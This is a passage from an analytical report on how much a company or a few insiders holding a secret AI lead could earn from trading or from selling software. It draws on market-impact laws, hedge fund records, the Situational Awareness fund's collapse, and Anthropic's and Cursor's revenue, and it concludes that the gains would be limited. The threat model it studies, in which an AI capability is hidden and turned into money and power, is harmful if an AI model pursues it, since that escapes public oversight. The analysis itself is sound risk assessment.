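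Spreading the same purchase over a longer time may not make it much cheaper. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) stresses that the constant does not depend on how quickly the trader fills the order.

Researchers disagree about why the square-root law holds (*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, 2025). *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo data to argue that orders move prices mechanically, whether or not the trader knows anything. If so, an AI trader would pay the full cost even if it hid its knowledge perfectly. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives the square-root law for trades that carry no special information, and finds that impact becomes closer to proportional to trade size when trading is strongly informed. In that case, an AI with excellent forecasts would see its costs rise faster with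 trade size than the square-root law predicts.

### What better forecasts could earn in US shares

The formula can give a rough figure for the whole American stock market. Assume that shares worth $1 trillion, a round number, change hands on each of 252 trading days a year. The results rise or fall in proportion to that number. Assume also that every price moves up or down by 2 per cent each day, that the AI makes an independent forecast for every stock every day, and that the effect of one day's trades disappears by the next. A forecaster who is right 62.5 per cent of the time then has an edge of 0.5 per cent, because it gains 2 per cent on 62.5 per cent of its money and loses 2 per cent on the rest.

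| Forecasts that are right | Edge per dollar | Best trade, as a share of daily volume | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.75% | 0.03% | 0.01% | $2.5 million |
| 56.25% | 0.25% | 0.7% | $1.5 billion |
| 62.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% | $11.7 billion |
| 75% | 1% | 11% | $93 billion |
| 100% | 2% | 44% | $747 billion |

The assumptions are mostly generous. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the forecasts would not be fully independent, and no one is known to have had an edge of 0.5 per cent in every stock on every day. The last row is also far outside the range in which researchers have confirmed the law.

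At the other end, the first row uses Medallion's reported accuracy and yields $2.5 million, far less than the billions the real fund earned. Medallion trades many times a day in many markets, its purchases and sales can partly offset each other, and the law overstates the cost of very small orders. Mercer's figure may also describe results after costs, or leave out that the winning trades were larger than the losing ones. The formula therefore suits a trader who makes a few large bets on good forecasts better than a business that makes millions of tiny ones.

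A large company could afford the capital needed. At an edge of 0.5 per cent, it would hold positions worth about $28 billion at a time, which would take $6 billion to $7 billion of its own money with Medallion's leverage. Insiders with $10 million could take only a tiny part of each trade, but their trades would barely move prices, so they would keep nearly the whole edge. They could therefore earn a much higher percentage return than the company.

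### The largest trading profits on record

The highest earnings now belong to market makers, which work differently from Medallion. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same asset throughout the day at slightly different prices, and earns the difference. Other people bring it their orders, so it is often paid for making trades possible, while a trader acting on a forecast moves the price against itself, which costs it money.

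Jane Street, Wall Street's leading market maker, made a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025 with 3,500 employees, according to Sen (2026) of Reuters. JPMorgan Chase, a much larger firm, made $35.8 billion from trading. Jane Street's closest competitors, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, made a little over $12 billion each. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that $15.5 billion of Jane Street's total came in the fourth quarter.

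The sums rose again in 2026. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that Jane Street had made more than $40 billion by mid-August, despite losing roughly $15 billion in July. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $7.3 billion for Citadel Securities, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and $11.4 billion for Hudson River Trading, more than four times its figure a year earlier.

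These totals overstate how much cash a trading edge brings in. They are revenue, before expenses. Citadel Securities' net income in its record quarter was $3.3 billion, or 45 per cent of revenue. Jane Street's figures also include paper gains on long-term investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Such investments can also lose money quickly. Jane Street's July loss came partly from its stake in Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, and partly from bad bets on Asian shares. Markets were also unusually volatile in 2026, and volatility increases market makers' income whether or not their forecasts improve.

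TCI Fund Management made $18.9 billion for its investors in 2025, the largest one-year gain ever recorded by a hedge fund. The figure comes from LCH Investments' annual survey, as reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025* (2026). The next largest gains in the survey were $15.6 billion at Bridgewater and $12.7 billion at D.E. Shaw (Institutional Investor, 2026).

All hedge funds together made $543 billion for their investors, also a record. Much of this required no edge, because stock and bond markets rose strongly. The 20 most successful managers earned 15.7 per cent on their clients' money, while a broad index of hedge funds returned 12.6 per cent. These figures imply that the top 20 managed roughly $740 billion, so the extra 3.1 percentage points come to about $23 billion. That is a crude measure of skill, but it is much closer to what better judgement earned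 than $543 billion is.

Like Medallion, other top hedge funds limit their size. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that most of the top 20 managers restricted new money or returned some in 2025. Citadel, the hedge fund company with the largest total gains in the survey, has returned more than $32 billion to investors since 2017. Managers generally earn fees on the money they hold, so they have little financial reason to return it unless they expect the extra money to reduce their returns.

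### What a newcomer lacks

An AI company with $10 billion could match Medallion's capital on its first day but not its borrowing. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote the 2019 book about Simons, told Whyte that "ample and cheap leverage" was an overlooked reason for Medallion's success, and that the fund got it because its returns were consistent. Banks would lend to a new fund against cash and shares, but until it had a track record they would probably lend less per dollar of collateral and charge more. An AI company could also pledge other assets, but a few insiders would have little to offer beyond the account itself.

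Access to markets also takes time. Exchanges deal only with their members, and everyone else trades through a broker. A newcomer can open a brokerage account fairly quickly but then depends on the broker's systems, fees and limits, and the broker sees its orders. Harvey believes that very cheap execution was one of the main reasons for Medallion's returns, and Renaissance also spent heavily on collecting and cleaning market data. A better model might reduce the work, but its owner would still need the data and the connections.

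A newcomer would find Jane Street's business especially hard to copy. A market maker needs links to exchanges and customers worldwide, and enough capital to buy what others want to sell at a bad moment. Sen notes that Jane Street has taken no outside capital and is structured to take large positions and hold them until they pay off. It also borrows on a scale that few private firms can, and was issuing $14.6 billion of bonds in the weeks after its July loss. Jane Street reached its record of $39.6 billion after decades of preparation, whereas a new AI fund would start with little besides better forecasts.

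The newcomer could get around some of this by working with an established trading firm, but the firm would want a large share of the profits and would soon realise that the forecasts were unusually good.

### Whether a much better AI could earn more

All these records come from people and the software they have built so far. An AI with a long lead over its rivals might find edges that no one has found, and because profit grows with the cube of the edge, a moderately larger edge could earn much more. A hedge fund can study only as many companies as its analysts have time for, but an AI company could run thousands of copies of a model, each studying a different stock. It would then find more good trades, though the limit on each one would remain.

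Wider search is the stronger part of this argument. Brown, one of the two people who rebuilt Medallion's stock trading, said at a 2013 conference that strong signals that made obvious sense "would have long ago been traded out". His firm instead looked for very large numbers of weak ones. More computing power and intelligence should help find and combine weak signals. But the data are very noisy, and greater intelligence can't produce a forecast from data that contain no predictive information.

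Some trading profits depend far more on speed than on intelligence. When news makes a price out of date, the fastest traders race to buy or sell before anyone corrects it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade. The races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume, but the total at stake was only about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. A more intelligent model would not increase that total, and a large model responds far too slowly to compete for it directly.

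*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct theoretical case for a ceiling on AI trading profits. In its model, human traders each receive some private information about what an asset is worth, while AI traders receive none and learn only from prices and their own profits. The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders because they can use prices as well as their own information. They also trade more cautiously to reveal less through the price. Even the least sophisticated humans do better than AI when their information is very good, because it beats anything the AI can infer from prices, or when it is very poor, because prices then contain too little for the AI to learn.

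These results assume that AI traders have no information advantage, which Dou and colleagues ruled out in order to study learning from prices alone. A secret lead would probably provide one. A strong general model could read company filings, court records, scientific papers and satellite images, and reach conclusions that human traders had missed. In the theory, it would be more like a human trader with very good private information, the type that does best. The theory does give a good reason to expect little from an AI that only studies past prices.

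Dou and colleagues also find that profits per AI trader fall towards zero as more of them use the same learned strategy. This would matter once rivals caught up and began making the same trades. Before then, the AI's sole holder could coordinate all its copies and have them stop trading before they moved the price against one another.

Price movements set an absolute limit on profit, because no forecast can earn more than the movement it predicts. In the simplified market above, even a trader who always knew the next day's prices would have an edge of only 2 per cent. The square-root law puts that trader's profit at $747 billion a year. If costs instead grew in proportion to trade size above 10 per cent of daily volume, in line with Bonart's result for strongly informed trading, the total would be about $400 billion. Bonds, currencies and foreign shares would add to this. Forecasts over several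 months could capture larger price movements, but would take months to pay off.

Other traders would also react. Every dollar the AI made beyond the market's general rise would come from someone who had traded against it. If it were right 75 per cent of the time, other traders would lose $93 billion a year to it, more than twice Jane Street's record revenue for 2025. Market makers watch their losses closely and would widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or offer to trade smaller amounts. The formula uses volume and costs from a market without such a trader, so its larger figures are probably too high.

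A reasonable estimate is that a new fund run by an AI company could earn $10 billion a year. That is somewhat more than Medallion's average return would earn on $10 billion, and close to what the formula gives for an AI that is right 62.5 per cent of the time. To reach an upper estimate of $100 billion, the fund would need much better forecasts than any known trader's, and other traders would have to be slow to respond. Both figures are annual rates at full size, and a new fund would spend part of its short lead growing to that size. Even a model that predicted the next day's American share prices perfectly could not earn trillions of dollars a year from trading.

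## Situational Awareness: a fund that reached $45 billion in two years

Situational Awareness, the AI-focused hedge fund whose losses contributed to Jane Street's bad July, grew much faster than Medallion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with no investment experience, launched it in 2024, around the time he published a 165-page essay of the same name predicting very rapid progress in AI. By early July 2026 the fund reportedly held $45 billion, and by the end of the month it had about $10 billion left. It had only eight employees at its peak, four of them working on investments, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

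The fund bought shares in companies that supply the AI industry with chips, data centres and electricity. It also shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to displace. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price.

### Deposits and trading gains

The fund grew through both investors' deposits and trading profits, and news reports rarely separate the two. Valyu (2026) puts the seed money at $225 million, from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Goldman (2025), a profile of the fund's founder, reported that the fund had more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. It had $3 billion at the start of 2026, according to Interactive Brokers, and more than $20 billion by about the end of May, according to Barchart (2026).

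The fund's reported returns give an estimate of how large it would have been at each date if nobody had added or withdrawn money since the previous date.

| Date | Reported size | Return since previous date | Size from returns alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | $0.225 billion | | | |
| October 2025 | $1.5 billion | 96% | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $3 billion | 56% | $2.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
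| End of May 2026 | $20 billion | 270% | $11 billion | $9 billion |
| Early July 2026 | $45 billion | 46% | $29 billion | $16 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $10 billion | −67% | $15 billion | −$5 billion |

The 2025 returns combine Goldman's figure for the first half of the year with later quarterly figures from Varun's blog post *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026). The calculation assumes that the fund broke even in 2024, which fits its reported gain of more than 1,000 per cent between launch and the end of May 2026. The 46 per cent return for June follows from gains of 270 per cent by the end of May and 439 per cent by the end of June.

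About $9 billion of the $20 billion at the end of May came from money that investors had added since January and the profits on that money. Investors put in about $2.4 billion if they added it all in January, or $9 billion if they added it all in May. The fund's trading gains for the five months were therefore between $8 billion and $15 billion.

The $45 billion figure is harder to explain. Ynet's *AI boom bet unravels* attributes it to one person familiar with the matter. Reaching it would have required $16 billion of new money in about a month, and a 67 per cent loss would then have left $15 billion instead of $10 billion. If the fund had $10 billion after losing 67 per cent, it must have started July with about $30 billion, which is almost exactly what the May figure and June's return imply. The $45 billion may include borrowed money, or investors may have withdrawn several billion dollars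 during July.

On the $30 billion reading, the fund made between $17 billion and $24 billion in the first half of 2026 and lost about $20 billion in July. Its investors as a group were between $2 billion down and $4 billion up for the year. Sen and Saini (2026) correctly report that the fund was still up 80 per cent, but that is the return on money invested on 1 January, and most of the money arrived later. Someone who invested at the start of July had lost two thirds of their money by the end of the month.

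### How borrowing multiplied the gains

The fund borrowed heavily from banks to buy shares. A fund with $100 of capital that borrows $300 can buy $400 of shares. If the shares rise by 10 per cent, they are worth $440. After subtracting the $300 debt, the fund has $140 of capital, a gain of 40 per cent before interest.

The rise also allows the fund to borrow more. It now owes $2.14 for each dollar of capital, and can borrow another $120 to return to three dollars of debt per dollar of capital. It then owns $560 of shares, so the next 10 per cent rise earns $56, up from $40. A fund that keeps doing this in a rising market grows exponentially, and its purchases help to push up the prices of the shares it already owns.

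Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a report that Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. That ratio probably applied to only part of the fund. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own loses all its capital when its shares fall by 25 per cent. Most of the AI shares that Aschenbrenner favoured fell by more than 30 per cent in the second half of July, and the software shares he had sold short rose by about as much, according to The Free Press (2026). The fund's 67 per cent loss suggests that it held roughly two dollars of positions, long and short combined, for each dollar of capital.

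More borrowing does not always mean faster growth, even for a trader who is right on average. Let *f* be the value of the shares held per dollar of capital, μ their expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, and σ their yearly volatility. If the trader keeps *f* constant, capital grows in the long run at a rate of about

growth = *f*·μ − *f*²·σ²/2

The growth rate is highest when *f* equals μ/σ², a result known as the Kelly criterion. For shares with an expected return of 50 per cent and a volatility of 50 per cent, the best *f* is 2. At an *f* of 4, the losses from volatility cancel the gains, so long-run growth is zero. The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness had this rule in mind when he told The Free Press that the lesson of the case was "You never go full Kelly".

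Better forecasts raise μ, which justifies more borrowing. But a trader who believes μ is 100 per cent when it is really 50 per cent will choose an *f* of 4 and end up with no growth. An AI company with a secret model would have had only weeks or months to find out how good the model's forecasts were.

### Margin calls and the sale to Citadel

A bank that lends against shares requires the borrower's own capital to stay above some fraction of the portfolio's value. If it drops below that level, the bank issues a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. A borrower who has none to spare must sell shares to repay part of the loan.

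In the example above, suppose the bank requires the fund's capital to be at least 20 per cent of its portfolio. The fund starts with $100 of capital in a $400 portfolio, or 25 per cent. A 10 per cent fall in prices reduces the portfolio to $360 and the capital to $60, or just under 17 per cent. The fund has to sell $60 of shares to get back to 20 per cent. If its own selling pushes prices down by another 5 per cent, the capital drops to $45 and the fund has to sell another $60 of shares. Prices have fallen by less than 15 per cent in total, but the fund has lost 55 per cent of its capital and sold just over a third of its shares at reduced prices.

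Situational Awareness went through a similar spiral in July. Investors had begun to doubt that the huge spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and chip shares were having their worst month since 2002. On Friday 24 July, the fund wrote to its investors about its losses. According to The Decoder, the letter also reported the 439 per cent gain for the first half of the year and invited new capital by 1 August. Several of the fund's largest holdings fell by 30 per cent or more over the next three trading days. Kim, who writes a newsletter on technology shares, thinks news of the letter spread and other hedge funds traded against the fund because they expected it to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

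The banks had helped create the problem. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that some had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital but were unwilling to wait for prices to recover. Barclays had already turned the fund away because so much of its money was in one sector.

By Wednesday 29 July the fund needed cash faster than it could sell shares on the open market, so it looked for a single buyer. Citadel agreed a price before trading opened the next morning. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel bought only the shares that the fund had financed with borrowed money. These shares were worth about $16 billion, and Citadel paid more than 10 per cent below market value, which cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. Most of the proceeds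 went to the fund's lenders.

Citadel could demand the discount because it was taking over the risk of selling the shares and the fund could not wait. The shares rose the same day, once traders knew that the forced selling was over. Bawa (2026) reports in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"* that Citadel had shed more than 80 per cent of the portfolio's risk within three weeks. Situational Awareness might have made a similar sale at much better prices if it had started in June.

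The fund survived, but it has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and closed to new money for now, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. At the end of September it was up 88.5 per cent for the year after fees. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) notes that this figure excludes a further fall in AI shares in October. In August the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), subpoenaed major banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, point out that such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is the target. The fund said it would cooperate.

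### How much of the money was spendable

At the start of July, most of the fund's gains were on shares it had not sold. To spend the gains on anything else, it would have had to sell the shares, repay the banks and return most of the remaining money to the investors it belonged to.

Borrowing makes the gap between paper gains and cash much wider. A fund with $400 of shares and $300 of debt reports $100 of capital. If it has to sell everything at a 10 per cent discount, it receives $360 and has $60 left after repaying the debt, a loss of 40 per cent of its reported capital. Without borrowing, the loss would have been 10 per cent. The holder of a secret AI lead who wanted to buy a data centre with trading profits would have to start selling weeks before the payment was due, and a hurried sale would cost much more.

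Private holdings were even harder to sell. The fund owned about $5 billion of Anthropic shares, half of what it had left at the end of July. Those shares had risen greatly in value since it first invested in 2025. In the last week of July, the fund tried to raise cash by selling $3.5 billion of them to two investment firms, but the deal failed. Anthropic has since listed its shares on the stock market, which gives them a public price and should make them easier to sell.

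### What the case implies for a secret lead

A gain of 270 per cent in five months is about 30 per cent a month, compared with Medallion's long-run average of about 4 per cent a month before fees. At 30 per cent, money doubles in a little under three months, so there is a real precedent for the doubling every three months in the earlier comparison of a company and a few insiders. At that rate, insiders who started with $10 million would have $17 million after two months, $48 million after six and $230 million after twelve.

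However, the rate is exceptional, and the fund did not sustain it for even seven months. Its average rate from January through July, including the July loss, was about 9 per cent. It is also doubtful that a company could turn $10 billion into $230 billion in a year, since Situational Awareness could not sell $16 billion of shares quickly without a large loss.

The fund grew quickly partly because it was open about its views. The essay attracted its first investors, and its record attracted more. Large American funds must also disclose some of their holdings every quarter. Goldman and Fortune (2026) note that these filings cover only purchases of US-listed shares, not short sales or foreign investments. But they revealed large positions in companies such as Bloom Energy and CoreWeave, and many investors copied them. Shares in T1 Energy, a solar company, surged after the fund disclosed a stake.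 A secret trader would have few imitators to push up the value of its holdings, though it would also be less exposed to rivals betting that it would have to sell.

Aschenbrenner's advantage was a belief about AI, and he had no private model that could forecast share prices. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay mostly set out what was already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies. Few investors shared that view in 2024, and he profited as more of them adopted it. His supporters also credit him with good judgement, noting that his fund bought when AI shares fell sharply in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model. Others point to luck, such as a large bet on Intel before the US government and Nvidia invested in the company. Two years of returns in one booming sector are not enough to separate skill from the effects of luck and borrowed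 money.

A company with a secret model would have stronger evidence about the future of AI than Aschenbrenner had. Like him, it could buy shares in chip makers, knowing that AI was further ahead than investors realised. But its profit would depend on when other investors changed their minds, which might happen only after the model became public. In July 2026, the shares fell by a third even though AI kept advancing and companies kept building data centres. A company with a two-month lead that borrowed heavily to buy such shares could be right about the technology and still lose most of its capital before anyone else learned of the model.

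## Anthropic and Cursor: how fast software brings in cash

A software company can bring in cash as soon as customers find its product useful enough to buy, without waiting for investors to change their minds. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, and Anysphere, the start-up that makes the coding tool Cursor, have two of the fastest-growing software revenues on record. Anysphere built Cursor largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

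### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose about 80-fold in 22 months.

| Date | Run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| About July 2025 | $5 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | $65 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion |
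| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion |

Most of the figures up to May 2026 come from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. The July 2025 figure is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), the February figure is from Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, and the July 2026 figure is from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The latest figure is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business news site TMTPost, adds that that figure was $10 billion higher than a month earlier.

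In the first ten months of 2026, the run rate tripled about every five months, slightly faster than in the invented example used to explain the cash formula. But Anthropic's actual revenue was much lower than the run rates. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the quarterly totals from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third.

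Dividing the run rates by twelve gives estimates for single months, such as $5.9 billion for September 2026 and $6.8 billion for October. These estimates fit the quarterly totals well. July and September add up to $11.3 billion, which leaves a plausible $5.6 billion of the quarter's total for August.

Compute is Anthropic's largest cost. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the prospectus, calculates that the company spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion, or about 59 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In the last quarter of 2025, compute had cost more than the company's revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). These sums must include research and training as well as serving customers, because in 2023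 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and had only $41 million in revenue.

Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 19 per cent for the second quarter and 15 per cent for the third. These margins leave out share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, neither of which used cash in the quarter. Together, the figures give a rough estimate of what Anthropic earned in its best periods.

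| Period | Revenue | Left after compute | Left after other running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months (September–October 2026) | $12.7 billion | $5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Six months (May–October 2026) | $33 billion | $14 billion | $5 billion |
| Twelve months (November 2025–October 2026) | $41 billion | $16 billion | At most $4.5 billion |

The extra six months in the last row add almost nothing after costs, because Anthropic was still spending more than it earned at the start of that year. The $81 billion run rate is about twice the revenue of the previous twelve months and at least 18 times what was left after running costs.

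Cash can arrive earlier or later than these estimates suggest. Tully reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, more than twice the adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Customer prepayments and bills not yet due may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also counts some revenue gross that its peers count net, which raises its headline figures relative to theirs, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

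Investors gave Anthropic far more money than customers did. Parekh puts the company's financing in the first half of 2026 at $110.8 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Investors were paying for a share of future income from models they could see customers buying.

### Where the growth came from

Much of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Rijo puts its net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, so customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two measures are comparable, roughly 75 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier.

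A seller with no customers starts much earlier on the growth curve. InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024. The run rate grew more than elevenfold that year, nearly as fast as in 2026, but Anthropic took in only $386 million.

The growth also seems to depend on having a better model than rivals. Revenue rose by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a weak period for the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to those of OpenAI and others. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. October's jump of $10 billion counts against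 this, but Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes the company's warning that growth may slow sharply.

If Mowshowitz is right, a seller would lose pricing power soon after a rival caught up. A secret holder's sales would probably continue after the lead window, but they would be worth less.

### Cursor's revenue and sale

According to Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?*, Cursor's run rate passed $100 million in January 2025, $500 million by June, $1 billion by November and $2 billion by February 2026, and reached about $4 billion by June 2026. If revenue grew smoothly between those dates, Cursor received about $0.6 billion in its best two months, $1.3 billion in its best six and $1.8 billion in its best twelve.

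Cursor kept little or none of this revenue. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates a gross margin of about −20 per cent, so serving customers cost about $1.20 for every dollar they paid. At that margin, Cursor lost $270 million in its best six months, before paying any programmers. Komo reports that the company reached a slightly positive gross margin in 2026, so the losses may have been smaller. Anysphere had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January 2026, several times the revenue these run rates imply up to then, so most of it must have come from investors.

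Cursor's business was also at risk because it depended on other companies' models. In September 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had ended its partnership with Cursor because it did not trust Cursor's new owner to follow OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor had been one of OpenAI's five largest customers, according to the jobs website Simplify's summary of the report. A company with a secret AI lead would own its model, so it would avoid both this risk and a supplier's mark-up.

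Cursor's owners made their fortune by selling the company. SpaceX obtained the right to buy it for $60 billion in April 2026 and announced the purchase in June, days after its own stock market listing (CBS News, *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). It completed the deal on 14 August. SpaceX paid in new shares, with cash only for fractions of a share (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026). The price was 15 times Cursor's $4 billion run rate, or more than 30 times its revenue in its best twelve months.

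That deal took two months to close after it was announced, so a holder with a two-month lead could not have completed even this last stage. A buyer offering $60 billion would also examine the company closely and want to know how it made its products.

### Why a secret holder could not copy either company

A secret holder could not sell access to its model, as Anthropic does, without revealing the capability on the first day. A tool like Cursor would soon reveal it too, because its users see the model's work all day. If Cursor had started fixing bugs that no public model could fix, its users would have noticed, and many of them work at companies that develop AI. A secret holder could therefore sell only finished products, such as an accounting program, a game or a database, which might be unusually good or cheap but would contain no trace of the model that wrote them.

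Each additional copy of a finished program, such as accounting software, costs the seller very little because it runs on an ordinary computer, whereas Anthropic has to run its models every time a customer uses them. The drawback is that sales of finished software don't rise with use. Anthropic's existing customers could increase their spending ninefold because they gave the models more work, but a company rarely needs nine times as much accounting software.

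### Writing the software is no longer the slow step

Engineers working with AI can already produce very large programs in weeks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes a larger project at GitHub, which rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

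Both were rewrites, which are easier than new products. The old program defines what the new one has to do, and engineers can find mistakes by comparing the two. Developers of a new product have to discover what customers want, often by giving them an early version and watching where they get stuck. A better model could shorten the writing and testing, but the developers would still have to wait for customers' reactions.

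Even so, someone with a model stronger than today's public ones could probably have a first product ready within a few weeks. Insiders as well as companies could afford to build it.

### Finding customers and getting paid

Selling to a large organisation takes several steps that depend on the buyer's staff. The supplier first has to find someone who has the problem the product solves and is willing to try it. The buyer's security team then asks where the supplier stores data, who can read it and how the supplier responds to attacks. Many American buyers also want an independent auditor's report that the supplier's safeguards have worked over several months, which a new company can't have at launch. The security team may also ask which AI systems the supplier uses, and a secret holder could not answer fully.

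Procurement comes next. Managers compare rival offers, find money in a budget they may have set the year before, and get approval from their superiors. Lawyers then negotiate who pays if the software fails or leaks data. After signing the contract, the buyer may have 30 or 60 days to pay the first invoice, although some buyers pay for a full year in advance.

Suppose that finding a customer and running a trial takes one month, security and procurement take two, the contract takes one, and payment takes one. If building the product takes two weeks, the first cash arrives after five and a half months. If building took a year, the cash would arrive after 17 months, so AI has already removed most of the delay. A model that could write the same product in an hour would save only two more weeks. On this schedule, a company with a two-month lead would receive nothing from large organisations before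 the lead ended. With a six-month lead it would receive two weeks of payments, and with a twelve-month lead, six and a half months of payments.

Individuals and small firms buy much faster than large companies. They can pay by card on the day they discover a product, with no security review or contract negotiation, but each one pays little. At $20 a month, the price of Cursor's standard plan in 2025, a company needs about 417,000 subscribers to reach an annual run rate of $100 million. Advertising to that many people is expensive for a new company.

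### What secrecy would cost a company

A generous estimate for one secret product assumes that the holder launches it after one month with a run rate of $100 million, the same as Cursor's in January 2025, and that revenue then grows as fast as Cursor's did. An upper estimate assumes ten such products at once. A company like Anthropic might manage this because it already has more than 11,900 customers that each spend over $100,000 a year, many of which have presumably approved it as a supplier. If a tenth of them bought a new product for $1 million a year, they would provide a run rate of about $1.2 billion.

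The company should compare this with what it would earn by selling the model openly. It could keep selling its older models either way, so secrecy costs it only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Anthropic's revenue growth in its best months gives a high estimate of that amount, assuming its revenue would have stayed flat without new releases.

| | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
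|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in its best period | $12.7 billion | $33 billion | $41 billion |
| Revenue if sales had not grown | $11.2 billion | $15 billion | $7 billion |
| Revenue given up through secrecy | $1.5 billion | $18 billion | $34 billion |
| Revenue from one secret product | $0.01 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Revenue from ten secret products | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |

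Secret software would earn much less than secrecy would cost in lost sales in all three windows. Subtracting the cost of compute narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If compute cost 59 cents per dollar of revenue, open sales would leave $14 billion of the $34 billion, still almost three times what ten secret products would bring in before costs.

The assumption of no growth probably overstates the cost of secrecy. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, and its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, so it can grow quickly without selling its best model to everyone. A company that grows more slowly also has less to lose. OpenAI's run rate rose from $5 billion at the beginning of 2025 to $13 billion in August, and the same calculation puts its extra revenue in that period at only about $2 billion. But a company that released nothing new might lose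 customers to rivals, and would find it harder to raise money. If secrecy had reduced Anthropic's fundraising in the first half of 2026 by even a fifth, the company would have raised $22 billion less.

Software alone would therefore give an AI company little reason to keep a model secret. Trading could be a better reason. A new fund might earn $10 billion a year at full size. In its best twelve months, Anthropic had $16 billion left after paying for compute, but less than $10 billion after all its running costs.

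The comparison is different for insiders, who can't sell the company's model openly and so give up none of that income. They would also have to sell without the company's name, customers or sales staff. If their product launched with a run rate of $1 million and grew as fast as Cursor did, it would bring in about $5 million within a year. That could make a few people rich, but it wouldn't buy any of the assets that give lasting power.

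### Whether a far better product could spread faster

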